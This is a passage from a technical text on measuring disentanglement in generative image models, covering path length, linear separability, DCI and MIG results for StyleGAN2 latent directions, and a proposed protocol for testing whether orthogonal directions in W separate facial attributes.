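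Higher distortion also correlated with lower DCI scores. In the Fréchet-mean paper, Choi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.91 for one face generator. The correlation was weaker for the standard StyleGAN2, and layers with low distortion varied considerably in DCI. The reason is again the rotation problem. Distortion compares subspaces, and even if every code had the same subspace, the axes of that subspace could still mix all the attributes.

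The score is more useful for deciding which layer to search. Both W, the last layer of the mapping network, and the layer before it had low distortion. In the StyleGAN2 faces that Choi and colleagues show, a GANSpace direction in the earlier layer opens the mouth without altering the rest of the face, while its counterpart in W also lengthens the nose. These are selected examples, but trying the earlier layer takes little effort.

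### Path length and linear separability

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced two tests because the existing disentanglement scores needed an encoder, which a GAN lacks. The first, perceptual path length, measures how quickly the picture changes on the way from one code to another. In the random input space, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) gives it, the formula is

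path length = E[d(G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε))) / ε²]

Here z₁ and z₂ are random codes, slerp moves between them along an arc, t is a random position on that arc, and ε is 0.0001. The distance d is LPIPS, the measure Wang and Ponce used. The idea is that in an entangled space, features missing from the pictures at both ends can appear halfway, which makes the path longer than necessary.

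For a step this small, d is close to ε²|FJu|², where u is the velocity along the path and F is the Jacobian of the features that LPIPS compares. Path length is therefore an average of squared effect lengths. It contains no inner product between the effects of two different directions, so it can't show whether those effects are orthogonal. Rotating the code doesn't change path length, so a short path isn't evidence that any axis controls a single factor.

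Linear separability measures how well a linear boundary can predict an image's attributes from its latent code. The test generates 200,000 images, uses classifiers to label them for 40 facial attributes, and discards the half about which the classifiers are least confident. It then uses a linear boundary to predict each attribute from the code. The score is the exponential of the total uncertainty that remains about the attributes when the code's side of each boundary is known, so a perfect score is 1. Lower is better for both linear separability and path length. The next table gives path length averaged over whole paths and at their end points only.

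| Generator and space | Path length, whole path | Path length, end points | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional generator, input space | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Style-based generator, W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based generator with noise inputs, W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |

The two tests don't always agree, so a shorter path doesn't necessarily mean that attributes are better separated. Moving from the traditional generator to W greatly improved separability but lengthened the whole path. Adding noise inputs, which supply random detail such as the placement of individual hairs, then halved the path length but barely changed separability.

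A disentangled space can be curved. *Geometry of Deep Generative Models for Disentangled Representations* (Shukla, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) compared a plain VAE with three models that store one labelled factor, such as a person's identity, in its own part of the code. That part was more curved than the VAE's latent space.

Separability supports the claim that attributes are easy to read from w, but not claims about the angles between attribute directions. Multiplying every code by an invertible matrix leaves the same pictures equally separable by a flat boundary, even if the matrix reduces the angle between two attribute directions from 90 degrees to 10.

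### GAN codes under DCI and MIG

Scores that depend on the axes can reveal differences between spaces that these two tests miss. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) applied DCI to several latent spaces of StyleGAN2. One of them, S, is the closest to the output image. Each layer of the generator multiplies w by learned weights and adds a constant, and the results set the strength of that layer's channels, the feature maps from which it builds the image. S combines these settings from all the layers and has several thousand entries. To compare the spaces, the researchers drew 500,000 codes, labelled the resulting images with 40 attribute classifiers, and kept 31 attributes.

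S was clearly more disentangled than the random input space, W, and W+, which gives each layer its own copy of w. The coordinate axes are exactly orthogonal in all four spaces, so latent orthogonality can't account for the ranking. Information can't explain why S beats W either, because the settings in S are a fixed function of w. What differs is where the axes point. (S also has many more axes, which gives a regression more chances to find one that matches an attribute. A random map from w to the same number of entries would be a useful control.)

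Khrulkov and colleagues scored individual sets of directions, which required adding an encoder to the GAN. They trained StyleGAN2 on a dataset with known factors, found ten orthogonal directions in W, and stacked them as the columns of a matrix N. Multiplying an image's latent vector w by N gives its ten coordinates along those directions. They then trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict these coordinates. The encoder could assign codes to real images, so they could score those codes with MIG as they would a VAE's.

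They compared GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's method, and their own DeepSpectral, which takes the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of a deeper layer at one fixed code. They trained eight GANs on each of the first three datasets in the table and repeated every method with five random seeds. They trained one GAN on Isaac3D, which has nine factors. The table entries are average MIG scores.

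| Directions | Toy cars | Rooms | Robot arm | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

Each set of ten directions scored in this table was orthogonal in W, yet on Isaac3D one method scored over three times as high as another. No method was best on all four datasets. DeepSpectral's success on the rooms suggests that deeper layers contain something that SeFa misses, but its construction guarantees orthogonal effects only at one code and one layer, and its scores varied widely between runs.

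On Isaac3D, SeFa's directions in an ordinary StyleGAN2 also beat two versions of InfoStyleGAN, a GAN trained for disentanglement, which scored 0.328 and 0.404. This is good evidence for the view that disentangled directions can be found after training, though it comes from a single generator. The table doesn't include ten random orthogonal directions for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed to each score. Encoder errors also affect the scores.

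Reasoning models that used the codes from SeFa's directions mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on visual puzzles made from the room pictures, even though the codes' average MIG was only 0.216. This fits Nai and colleagues' finding that such puzzles depend more on the information in a code than on its axes.

### What one can test without labels

Latent cosines, effect angles, the Hadamard gap, total correlation, path length, distortion and comparisons between training runs can all be used on unlabelled images. In *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) reasoned that if a VAE's training favours particular axes, as Rolínek and colleagues argued, then a design that disentangles well should develop in the same way from any random start. They measured how much the changes in the decoder's activations during training, for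 a fixed set of images, differed between runs of the same design.

They tried this on the flat shapes, with five values of β and five sizes of latent code. The rank correlation between their ranking of the designs and the ranking by MIG was 0.60 with five runs per design and 0.69 with 25. The method is useful where no labels exist, but it rates designs and not single models, so it can't pick out a lucky run. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the axes are the right ones, as we saw in the example of the two lamps.

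Without labels, the tests in this group can show whether directions are consistent, distinct or stable, but not whether they match age, gender or any other named attribute. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that the images alone can't determine this. A notion of age has to come from outside the images, such as from a person looking at them or, on a larger scale, from an attribute classifier.

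### A test for one face generator

Suppose someone reports that ten directions in the space W of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces are nearly orthogonal. The test below would show whether this near-orthogonality is meaningful. It combines parts of the studies above, and its sample sizes are suggestions.

1. **Record where orthogonality comes from.** If the method imposes it on the latent directions, skip their cosines. Otherwise, compare the cosines with the chance value of 0.044.
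2. **Draw the base points.** Generate 200 codes by passing random inputs through the mapping network. A single average face is not enough, because effects change from code to code.
3. **Measure the effects.** Move each code a small step forwards and backwards along each direction, and divide the difference in the output by the distance between the two. Do this for an early layer, a middle layer, the pixels and the features that LPIPS uses. Ten directions and 200 codes need only 4,000 images.
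4. **Compute the angles.** At each code and layer, put the inner products of the ten effects in a table G. From G, compute the average absolute cosine over the 45 pairs and the Hadamard gap. Averaging signed cosines would let positive and negative overlaps cancel, as they do for tilted bars.
5. **Compare with random directions.** Use two kinds. Fresh random directions in W show whether the search found anything at all. Random rotations of the ten directions within their own subspace show whether these particular axes matter. The rotations need no new images, because a rotation R simply turns G into RᵀGR, so one can try 1,000 of them and see where the original set ranks. (If the ten directions aren't orthogonal to begin with, first choose an orthonormal basis for their subspace and rotate that.)
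6. **Re-score the attributes.** Walk along each direction from every base point in seven steps and have classifiers score each picture, which takes 14,000 images. Repeat this for a few of the rotated sets.

For the last step, *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) provides a good procedure. It first removes from each code its component along the direction, so that all the walks start from a neutral point. It then fits a straight line to each attribute's scores along each walk. The slope measures how much the attribute changes, and R² measures how steadily. The procedure keeps the walks separate because the same direction can affect faces differently. In the paper's example, one "youth" direction changes little besides age in the first face, alters the smile in the second, and removes the glasses from the third.

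Some attribute scores are harder to move than others, so dividing each slope by the standard deviation of that score over random pictures makes the slopes comparable. The attribute with the steepest slope after this division is the direction's target, and the side effect is the average size of the other slopes relative to the target's. The same rule has to apply to the rotated sets, because choosing the target after seeing the results makes any direction look better. Classifiers can also make mistakes. One trained on photographs in which older people wear glasses may give a higher age score when glasses appear, so it helps to have people check some of the walks.

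The main result is a comparison between the ten directions and their random rotations.

| Effects closer to right angles than after rotation? | Smaller side effects than after rotation? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In this generator, orthogonal effects and separate attributes go together, as the geometric view predicts. |
| Yes | No | The directions separate changes in the image, but not the attributes that people name. |
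| No | Yes | The directions are useful controls, but the attributes have overlapping effects, so orthogonality is the wrong criterion for them. |
| No | No | These axes are no better than others in the same subspace, and their reported orthogonality came from chance or from the method. |

The second outcome is plausible, since SeFa's orthogonal directions in PGGAN failed to separate gender from age. A "no" in the first column needs a further check, because if all ten effects are equally strong and already orthogonal, every rotation keeps them orthogonal and the comparison can't favour any axes.

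The angles between effects may also depend on the layer where they are measured, so a claim of orthogonality should name the layer. If the effects are orthogonal in an early layer but not in the pixels, later layers have mixed them. If they are orthogonal in the pixels but not in LPIPS features, people may still see the changes as overlapping.

The results may also vary between base points. A direction that changes only age in most faces but also adds glasses in a fifth of them can still score well on average. Researchers can then limit the claim to the faces where the direction works, or recompute the directions at each code, as the Local Basis does. If the ten directions do no better than random ones even in their average effect on the attributes, the search has failed, even if the angles are close to 90 degrees.
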